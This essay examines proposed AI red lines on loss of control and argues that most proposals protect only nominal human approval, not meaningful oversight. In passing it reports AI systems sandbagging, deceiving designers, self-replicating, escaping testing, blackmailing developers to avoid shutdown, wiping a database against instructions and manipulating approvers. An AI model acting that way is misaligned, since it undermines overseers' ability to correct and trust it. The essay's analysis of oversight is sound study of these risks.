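# Nominal and Meaningful Human Oversight: What AI Red Lines on Loss of Control Protect

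## Red lines, loss of control and two kinds of oversight

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a red line is an absolute prohibition on a particular use or behaviour of AI. Supporters cite arms control as a precedent, especially the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons outright. Some proposed red lines concern harm that people could do with AI, such as building weapons or watching whole populations. Others prohibit AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, and from deceiving the people who oversee them. These are loss-of-control red lines, because each forbids behaviour that would take a system out of human control.

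A loss-of-control red line depends heavily on the overseer, the person whose job is to watch an AI system and approve, correct or stop what it does. Overseers with the same formal powers can differ greatly in what they are able to notice.

### Uses and behaviours

The campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A red line on uses limits what people and organisations may do with AI. The campaign's examples include giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons and scoring citizens on their social conduct. A red line on behaviours limits what a system may do, regardless of who instructs it. Examples include replicating without human authorisation. The campaign also proposes a "termination principle", which forbids developing any system that people cannot shut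 down immediately if they lose meaningful control of it.

The same harm can call for both a red line on use and a red line on behaviour. A civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives several paired examples. A red line on the use of AI for surveillance bars a city government from running such a system in public spaces, even though the software is capable of it. The matching line on behaviour requires the software itself to be incapable of surveillance, so a household assistant would have to refuse to track the neighbours' movements even if its owner only wanted to keep an eye on the street.

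Deployers and users are responsible for forbidden uses, while developers are responsible for forbidden behaviours. The post calls for developers to prove before release that a system will stay within the line. It compares this with nuclear power, where an operator has to demonstrate an extraordinarily low probability of failure before switching anything on. It also concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not supply such proof. Nobody can trace well enough why a model produces a given output, and outsiders keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards.

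In practice, red lines on how people use AI and red lines on how AI systems behave can be hard to separate. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction in one list of boundaries for AI systems, although the last normally involves a person who wants the weapon. Loss-of-control red lines are the clearest case of limits on behaviour, since a system could cross one without any human wrongdoing. Yet a ban on unapproved copying or self-improvement stops applying as soon as somebody approves the action, whereas no official can waive a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

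### The proposals so far

The best-known early list came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five headings: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. The Global Call followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, who urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any particular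 red line and leaves the drafting to scientists and diplomats.

A year later, on 21 September 2026, twenty-two political leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission took up the theme in more general terms. They signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day.) The call asks for mandatory testing before release, common standards, and work towards an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. It does not name any behaviour to ban. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. He discusses the call alongside the hacking of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by AI agents that summer, during a test run by OpenAI, and President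 Trump's rejection of any international scheme to govern AI the day after the leaders signed. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' words but asked for stronger measures, including a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The latest follow-up, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) of 9 November, cites the leaders' call among its foundations. It records agreement on predictable regulation, transparency, risk management and rigorous evaluation. The campaign's deadline is a few weeks away, and governments have found it easier to agree on testing than on prohibition.

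The scientists, the campaigners and the leaders all cite human control as a reason for their positions. In Beijing the scientists named two sources of catastrophic risk, "misuse and loss of control". The campaigners, citing many experts, expect that within a few years "meaningful human control" will get harder and harder to keep. The leaders wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". None of them explains in these passages how to tell whether a person formally in charge of a system controls it, though the campaigners' adjective "meaningful" suggests they know that someone can be formally in charge without having control.

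### Nominal and meaningful oversight

Suppose a city uses software to decide who receives help with rent, and its rules say that no decision takes effect until a clerk approves it. The clerk's screen shows a name, a case number, the decision, and buttons to approve or reject it. The applicant's file is in another department's database, which he cannot open. Six hundred decisions arrive each day, which leaves him 48 seconds for each one if he works an eight-hour shift without a break. One morning the software mistakes an applicant's yearly pension for a monthly one and turns her down. The clerk has the authority to reject the decision, but he approves it because he has no way of knowing that it is wrong.

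This is nominal oversight: a person has the formal power to approve or stop, but in practice cannot detect or prevent errors.

Suppose instead that the clerk can open the file. He has twenty minutes for each case, enough training in the benefit rules to see that the pension figure makes no sense, and a manager who will not hold it against him when he sends a case back. His oversight is now meaningful, because he has the power, knowledge, time and motive to detect and prevent errors. (The European Union's AI Act uses the word "effective" for what it requires of overseers.) The city has kept the rule that requires his approval but changed nearly everything else, at some expense, because at twenty minutes a case the day's six hundred decisions need twenty-five clerks instead of one. That expense partly explains why an office might settle for the cheaper arrangement without anybody having decided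 to make oversight nominal.

The two offices are hard to tell apart from outside. Each records a human sign-off for every decision, with a name and a time, and the record looks the same however carefully the clerk examined the case. Counting rejections is of limited help. A clerk who sends back two cases in a thousand may be approving bad decisions, or he may be reading every file carefully and finding that the software is rarely wrong. Oversight can also be partly nominal and partly meaningful. A clerk who has the file but only 48 seconds to look at it will catch the most obvious mistakes and miss the pension.

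The clerk's position also shows what "control" has to include. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines it as being able to oversee an AI system and to "adjust or halt its behaviour" when the system does something unwanted. The clerk in the first office can halt any decision, but he cannot tell which decisions are unwanted, so he could stop an unwanted one only by luck. By the report's definition he does not control the software, even though the office's organization chart would show that he does.

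### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 report distinguishes two ways people can lose control of AI systems. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by obscuring what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. It may do so because somebody designed or instructed it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend.

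In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI and stop exercising real oversight, without any system resisting them. They may hand the decisions over entirely or keep only a sign-off. According to the report, this can happen because the system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or for anyone to have a reason to try. It can also happen because people trust the system so strongly that they stop checking, and no rule requires them to continue. The report bases this concern partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company or government that fears falling behind may delegate more than it otherwise would.

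The rent office is a small example of the passive case. Its software doesn't need to plan or deceive, and a reasonably good spreadsheet would do. The city hasn't lost control in the report's full sense, because it could still switch the software off tomorrow and hire clerks. The full sense requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The worry is what happens when many institutions make many important decisions this way, and the people who could have taken those decisions back have left or never learned how.

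Researchers have begun to study passive loss of control as a problem in its own right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models it mathematically as a game between an AI agent and a human. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the human, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. Even if neither is hostile, a harmful action can go unchecked when the agent acts and the human trusts it. Loss of control can also vary in speed, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that it could happen instantly or gradually over years. The vocabulary is still unsettled, as the 2025 report acknowledges, and other papers divide the subject differently.

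The 2025 report observed that researchers had given the largest share of their attention to active and unintentional scenarios. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit the chapter on loss of control to active scenarios. A footnote sets aside passive scenarios, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance, and refers readers to a later section on human autonomy that partly covers similar scenarios. According to the chapter, loss of control depends on whether AI systems have capabilities that could undermine control, whether they tend to use them that way, and whether people deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so.

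This emphasis is reasonable because the chapter deals with outcomes from which recovery would be extremely difficult or impossible, and a system that hides its actions and resists shutdown is the most direct way to reach one. Recent events also support it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues took their examples of models that disabled oversight mostly from laboratory settings. By September, the leaders who signed the call could cite AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

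The loss-of-control red lines share the chapter's focus. Its table of worrying capabilities includes deception and autonomous replication, and the scientists in Beijing had proposed a red line against each. Passive loss of control requires neither capability. It happens when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, so red lines that prohibit system behavior do not, on their face, cover it.

The two kinds of oversight affect each other, so the red lines are still relevant to meaningful oversight. If a system feeds its overseer false information, her oversight is nominal however much time and training she has. A working ban on deception therefore protects one of the things that meaningful oversight needs. The red lines also depend on meaningful oversight, because somebody has to notice when a system crosses one, and an overseer who has stopped looking is unlikely to.

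The clerk's problem could also arise in an AI laboratory. In this example, an international agreement bars any system from starting work on an improved version of itself until a named engineer approves. The system submits a full proposal each time, conceals nothing and waits for her answer. The proposal runs to thousands of pages of code and test results, much of it produced by other AI systems, and she cannot understand parts of it. A competitor is about to release a stronger model, and her managers want an answer by the end of the afternoon. She approves the proposal, as she does every month, and each new system is harder for her to understand than the last. No system has copied or improved itself without permission, and none has deceived anyone. Do people still control anything if every system obeys the ban in this way?

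## What the wording of the red lines protects

One way to test a proposed red line is to apply it to the engineer who approves a new AI system every month without understanding it, assuming she holds whatever power of approval the red line creates. If she can approve every system unread and still comply, the red line protects only her right to approve. If she can't, some of its wording must concern what she knows or does before she approves.

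This is a crude test of wording. A treaty body could later add definitions or interpret a short clause generously. But most of the proposals are only a sentence or two long, and governments would start negotiating from those sentences.

### The Beijing statement

At the IDAIS dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, scientists proposed a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban would also cover creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so it would apply to a model that designs its successor as well as one that copies its own files.

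The word "explicit" means that a system could not treat an unanswered request as a yes. It does not clearly rule out a single approval given in advance for all the copies a system makes in a year. "Assistance" is more demanding, because a system that had permission would still break the rule if it did the entire job alone. In a laboratory, though, somebody nearly always contributes something. An engineer who reserves the computers for a training run has assisted with it, even if she never opened the proposal. The clause also sets no conditions on who the human is, so an intern or an overseas contractor could approve.

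Approval given without reading the request therefore complies. The scientists backed their list with demands on developers and governments. Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and access to global markets would depend on meeting a common standard. These measures would make the ban harder to evade, but they would not make the approval better informed, because developers would have to demonstrate that no system copies or improves itself without permission. The engineer's company could prove that mathematically, since each of its systems requests her approval and waits for it. The statement mentions human oversight by name only once, when it recommends automating the testing of models with "appropriate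 human oversight", and the scientists did not explain what would be appropriate.

Under the ban on power-seeking, no AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and ...". The ban has no explicit exception for actions that humans approve, but the word "unduly" may create one. Suppose a manager gives an AI system access to the company's bank accounts because the system asked for it. The system has gained power, but the company's lawyers would argue that the gain was not undue because the manager approved it.

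The ban on cyberattacks has a similar problem. It covers only attacks that a system executes "autonomously", so an attack that somebody approved with a click may not count. IDAIS uses the same word to summarise the Beijing list. On its page about past meetings, it describes the scientists as opposing systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators", without mentioning approval or assistance. It is therefore unclear from the summary whether replication still counts as autonomous if someone has approved it.

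### The deception clause

Unlike the others, the last item on the Beijing list concerns what people believe. It rules out any system that can "consistently cause" its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines. Nobody can approve an exception. "Cause" is also broader than "lie". A system could cause a misunderstanding by deliberately underperforming in a test (known as sandbagging) or by giving a true but one-sided report. Perhaps it could also do so by producing so much material that readers misunderstand it. On that broad reading, the engineer's laboratory might be in breach if the thousands of pages lead her, month after month, to underestimate what the next system could do, because a system would then have consistently caused one of its designers to misunderstand it.

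This clause comes closer than any other in the statement to protecting an overseer's knowledge, but it is still very narrow. It covers only designers and regulators, which leaves out the clerk in the rent office, nurses, loan officers and most other people who will ever oversee an AI system. It also applies only to deception about the system's readiness to cross the other red lines, so a system could mislead its own designers about the quality of its code without crossing one. Finally, the word "consistently" means that occasional successful deception is not covered, although a system might need only one well-timed deception.

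Misunderstanding something also differs from not understanding it, because someone who misunderstands has a false belief. An engineer who never opens the proposal has no belief about its contents, and no system caused her ignorance. The clause would protect her from false information if she looked into the proposal, but it gives her no reason to do so.

### Later dialogues and campaigns

IDAIS's next statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, came out of a meeting in Venice in September 2024. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. This adds a reviewer outside the company who could ask difficult questions. But the Venice statement adopts the Beijing red lines, including their exception for approved copying and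 improvement.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the dialogue turned to deception. The signatories stressed that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to IDAIS's summary, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The word "never" rules out these actions even when a human approves them. The protection this proposal would offer depends on which actions the red lines cover.

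The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is similarly open-ended. Its text asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and prohibited acts appear only among the campaign's examples. One example, replication without human authorisation, matches the Beijing clause but omits the word "assistance", and approval given without reading the request easily satisfies it. The campaign's termination principle, on immediate shutdown, depends more on an off switch than on a person who approves actions. An operator who has never looked at the system complies as long as the switch works. However, she may never know when to use it, because noticing a loss of meaningful control requires some of the knowledge she lacks.

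Seventy-six experts from sixteen countries tried to be more specific in December 2025, at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law held in London that year. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the account published by the organiser, The Future Society, lists ideas that had notable support but not full consensus. One was an outright ban on systems that update their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves) while in use. Others would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and ban communication between models in hidden codes.

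None of these has an exception for approval, so a careless approver cannot weaken them. The participants' reason for the ban on live updating also concerns overseers: capabilities should not evolve "faster than humans can monitor, understand and control". People can at least study a model whose weights are fixed, but they may not do so, and the participants seem to have seen that danger. They expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that "superficial human oversight" was enough to get around a red line. The engineer's monthly signature is close to what they predicted.

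A more recent civil-society text drops the approver inside the company. On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect published its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with The Future Society and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. The three organisations want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". They complain that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and propose a common, independently verified threshold. An independent authority would make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors, rather than companies, would decide what to test and could publish their findings.

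Here the engineer's signature would have no effect once her company reached the threshold. An authority that approved every file unread would hardly be verifying anything, so this wording does better on the test than Beijing's. But the signatories do not specify who would decide that self-improvement had become safe. The threshold would also presumably measure how capable the systems are or how much of the research they do, and below it the engineer could go on signing as before. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) takes much the same position for the Future of Life Institute. He wants limits to last until researchers have done the work to make self-improvement safe, and he wants investment in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China.

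*Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, is the only one of these texts to say that overseers themselves must be able to understand what they oversee. It says humans should have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". The clerk with no access to the file has authority but not capacity, so his office would fail this test. But the clause requires only the ability to understand, so a well-trained clerk who can open the file but never does would pass. The declaration also lets humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", so a society that chose to delegate nearly all of them would still comply.

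### What governments have signed

The leaders' call of 21 September 2026 contains the sentence about "human direction, oversight and control" but prohibits no act, so someone who approves without reading would not violate it. The call comes closest to requiring knowledge where it says, in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published, that companies should submit to independent evaluation by "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". That fairly describes meaningful oversight, but it applies to outside testers before release. The call does not oblige anyone to act on what the testers find, and an executive could approve the release without opening a damning report.

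The call's authority also depends on who signed it. At launch, nobody from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India or Japan had signed. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Türkiye. The call remained open for endorsement, and the list apparently grew. A day after launch, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 24 September, AI Safety Connect was reporting more than 27 heads of state and government.

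Some officials have been more specific about which behaviour worries them. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, asked states on 7 September to agree on international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He considers AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Chinese officials have talked about stopping AI, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, includes a statement that mankind must have the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". The same sentence calls for detection and evaluation over the whole life of an AI system, without which nobody would recognise a critical moment.

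*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call of November and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth. The Dutch government reproduces the call under a slightly different title, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In the Élysée's version, the signatories committed themselves to building "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". That framework might one day include requirements for overseers. For now, the promise closest to control is the shutdown mechanism, and a company can install one without deciding who should watch the system or what that person should know.

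The table sets out how the main proposals do on the test.

| Proposal and prohibited act | Who must approve | What that person must know | Does unread approval comply? | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing: a system copies or improves itself | Any human, who must also assist | Nothing specified | Yes | Approval records; whether a system under test acts without approval |
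| IDAIS, Beijing: a system unduly increases its power | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Unclear; approval may make the gain look due | The accounts, tools and access rights that a system holds |
| IDAIS, Beijing: a system misleads designers or regulators about the other lines | Nobody can | Nothing, though the ban protects true beliefs about the system | No approval excuses deception, but someone who never looks is not deceived | Whether evaluators' estimates match what the system can do |
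| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: a system replicates without authorisation | Any human | Nothing specified | Yes | Approval records |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: people cannot shut a system down at once | Nobody; someone must be able to stop it | Nothing specified | Yes, if the switch works | Shutdown drills |
| The Future Society, Athens Roundtable: a system updates its own weights in use | Nobody can | Nothing specified | No | Whether the weights have changed between two dates |
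| AI Safety Connect: self-improvement beyond a common threshold | Independent verifiers, in effect | Whatever verification takes | Not within the company | How much of the research AI does; auditors' findings |
| Stop the Race to Replace Humans: people lack the capacity to understand or override a system | Humans in general | Enough to be able to understand | Yes, if the approver could have understood | Training and access to information, with difficulty |
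| President of the Republic of Finland, leaders' call: no specific act | Nobody named | Evaluators must be "qualified" | Yes | Whether testing and outside evaluation took place |

Records, shutdown switches and model weights are the easiest things to inspect, but inspecting them reveals little about what an overseer thinks or understands.

### Loss of control in laws and definitions

Lawmakers have also defined loss of control itself, usually to require companies to assess the risk or report incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected these definitions and found no agreement on how capable a system must be, whether people can regain control afterwards, or whether what they lose is control or oversight.

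The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in following the AI Act, has the broadest of the official definitions of loss of control. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and mitigate, and describes it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition focuses on what people can do and does not specify how they might lose the ability. Read literally, it covers the engineer, who can shut each system down but can hardly direct one reliably if she cannot follow its proposals.

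Stix and colleagues point out that this definition is very broad. It would arguably already cover a model that cheats on a test, and the coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Neither would count under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires no clear path to regaining control. A definition broad enough to include the engineer's case may therefore include so many others that hers gets little attention.

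American texts concentrate on events and on what systems do. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers are to identify, respond to and report. A company can report an incident because it happened on a particular day and somebody noticed, but the engineer's decline has no date. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the longest definition of loss of control. Each of its seven alternatives describes an AI system misbehaving, for example by deviating from its operators' rules, pursuing different goals or subverting shutdown mechanisms. One alternative is that the system alters safety constraints "without authorization", which again raises the question of whether a signature counts as authorization when the signer hasn't read what they signed.

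*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act among state measures against high-risk uses and behaviours. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind such laws cite similar concerns: AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. These are all examples of active loss of control.

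The definition most favourable to meaningful oversight comes from a report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND, which Stix and colleagues quote. It refers to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Oversight can fail in this sense because a system evades it or because nobody is paying attention.

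Stix and colleagues respond to the confusion by grading loss of control instead of settling on one definition. They grade it by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more damage and to halt the process it has already set off. The mildest of their three grades, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

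To find examples to place on the scales, the researchers went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, and four of them end in extinction. All 12 are above the boundary, so deviation, the mildest grade, has no worked example from the literature. The researchers also used the same dollar estimate for both scales, so the graph cannot show an event that does little damage at first but is very hard to reverse.

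Passive loss of control may cause harm that is small in dollars but hard to interrupt. A thousand wrong decisions in a rent office would cause far less than 1.4 billion dollars in damage, but the harm might be very hard to stop if nobody remained who knew how to make the decisions by hand. The persistence scale could in principle capture this if persistence were measured separately. The authors exclude "human disempowerment", people's loss of influence over their own affairs, because it is too uncertain for their method.

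### Why drafters prefer acts that they can test

The red lines are worded this way for a practical reason. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the post on the OECD's website, argues that a red line works only if people can test whether a system will cross it. It says drafters should start with one kind of behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another that is definitely not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case until little ambiguity is left. The burden of proof then passes to developers.

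The post uses power-seeking as its difficult example. It is unclear whether a system seeks power when it answers persuasively, or when it obtains more computing capacity for a harmless task that its user set. Power-seeking could be defined as any action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in future, or the problem could be handled with a list of special cases. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes", such as two models running where there was one before.

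By that standard, a requirement of informed approval looks more like the red line on power-seeking than the one on replication. An inspector can check whether the engineer signed, but to check whether she understood the proposal, he would have to question her or repeat part of her review, and two inspectors might disagree about the result. Drafters who want an agreement that rival states can verify therefore have good reason to require only a signature.

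The contrast between testable and vague acts is less sharp than it seems, because the Beijing clause covers improvement as well as copying. Experts at the Athens Roundtable noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and that the process is continuous, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The Future Society lists this among the main obstacles to a red line. Drafters have accepted vagueness about improvement because they consider the danger serious enough, and they could do the same for approval.

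Researchers who assess the danger have also tended to leave out the passive side. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could let a system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The term means that evidence for it exists but has serious limitations, and is not an estimate of probability.

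Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Replication is the easiest act to define, but it had some of the weakest evidence, which was only "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. However, the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Such assessments may lag behind the most capable systems, according to the review.

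Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control and also what they call delegated control, where a system acts on its own estimate of what people would approve. They mention computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that delegating decisions entirely would itself amount to losing control, but set the matter aside because it raises "distinct safety challenges". They focus on systems that seek power because it is harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable. The exclusion is a sensible way to limit a study, and they list it among the limitations. But a diplomat who relied on the review to decide which red lines evidence supports would learn nothing about cases where people stop overseeing a system.

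### The case for the existing wording

Suppose the rent office does everything right and gives the clerk the file, twenty minutes and proper training. But the software has copied itself to a server abroad, where the city cannot correct it, and keeps sending out decisions under the city's name. The clerk's better working conditions then no longer help anybody. Meaningful oversight requires a system that stays where people can inspect and stop it. If the system evades its overseers, even careful ones cannot do their job. A ban on evasion may therefore be necessary for every kind of oversight, though it is not sufficient for the meaningful kind.

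Governments may also be right to agree first on protecting people's ability to stop a system. As long as people can do that, an institution can repair nominal oversight later by hiring more staff and giving them more time, but no amount of staff training will bring back a system that has escaped. Governments that can agree on only a few short clauses have reason to use them to prevent losses they could not undo. A clause about systems copying themselves is also more likely to survive a negotiation than one about what an engineer understood at a particular moment.

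This is a strong argument for forbidding systems to act without approval, but a weaker one for leaving approval undefined, because the ban depends on the approver even when a system does work against its overseers. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate "insufficiently informed human users" into granting them more permissions. The Athens participants worried that a system without access to a resource could persuade a person to obtain it. Under the Beijing clause, a copy obtained this way would have explicit human approval and, very likely, human assistance. The deception clause might cover the manipulation if it consistently misled a designer about the system's dangerous capabilities. If the approver read nothing, a system that aimed to spread could get approval with an honest request, without manipulating anyone.

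## What an overseer needs in order to control anything

To turn down that honest request, the approver would have had to read it, see the danger in it, and be able and willing to refuse. Her right of approval gives her only the power to refuse. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that, for automated decisions in general, just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Researchers' accounts of what else an overseer needs overlap a good deal, but researchers disagree about whether people have to control the AI itself.

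### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if she has causal power (some action open to her would avert it), self-control (she can carry that action out), epistemic access (she knows about both the risk and the action) and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent the harm). On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions.

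**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and what it requires depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. The overseer lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or the university routinely ignores the overseer's objections. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options" because they only seem to offer a choice. An option can be real even if it is unattractive, such as halting an entire production line.

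**Epistemic access** means knowing enough to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The rent clerk who cannot open the applicant's file fails this condition. A judge with the whole file can fail it too, if she sees a computer's score rating the defendant at high risk of reoffending before she has formed her own view. The score then anchors her judgment, and she tends to notice the facts that support it. She might judge the case better if the court withheld the score until she had made up her mind.

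**Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Drunkenness, lack of sleep, and the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. Even if she is conscientious and well informed, she may miss the moment when she needs to intervene.

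**Fitting intentions** are the wish to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. In an extreme failure, a racist overseeing a university admissions system deliberately overrides high rankings of people of colour. In a milder case, a personnel manager may have to watch a hiring system for unfairness while also inviting only the candidates who seem best, and these duties can conflict. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may encourage them to look harder, but someone who must file a report every time she overrides the system may let a doubtful case through.

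Dull or hopeless work can also wear down a willing overseer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as learning the AI's weaknesses and looking for points it had wrongly awarded, or making sure that borderline cases were fair. The results suggest that an employer who demands a check of everything may use up the motivation that checking depends on, though four workshops can't show which approach catches the most errors.

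The rent clerk needed power, knowledge, time and motive for meaningful oversight. Sterz and colleagues don't treat time as a separate condition, because a shortage of it undermines the others. An overseer with only a few seconds may not understand a warning, and if the override button works only for a split second, she has no real power to use it.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If an office appoints a clerk who lacks them so that it has someone to blame, the clerk is not a safeguard and cannot fairly be blamed. Overseers seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

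Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since overseers in a factory and a court need different amounts. That is sensible in a general theory, but someone drafting a red line can use it only to decide what to require, not how much.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers had encountered this problem earlier, in work on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments were asking for "meaningful human control" over the use of force without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person who only pushes a button when a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little.

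The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns how the system would behave if circumstances were different. A weapon that holds its fire because there are children at the target meets the condition only if it would also have behaved appropriately if armed men had been there instead.

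A run of correct results does not prove that a system is responding to the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, seemingly very well. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was using the snow to identify wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The same question applies to a person's sign-off. An engineer who approves a new AI system every month may have approved only safe ones so far. But if she would have approved a dangerous one just as readily, she is approving because of the deadline, not because of what is proposed. We can describe nominal oversight fairly exactly as approval that would have been the same whatever the system had proposed.

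The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

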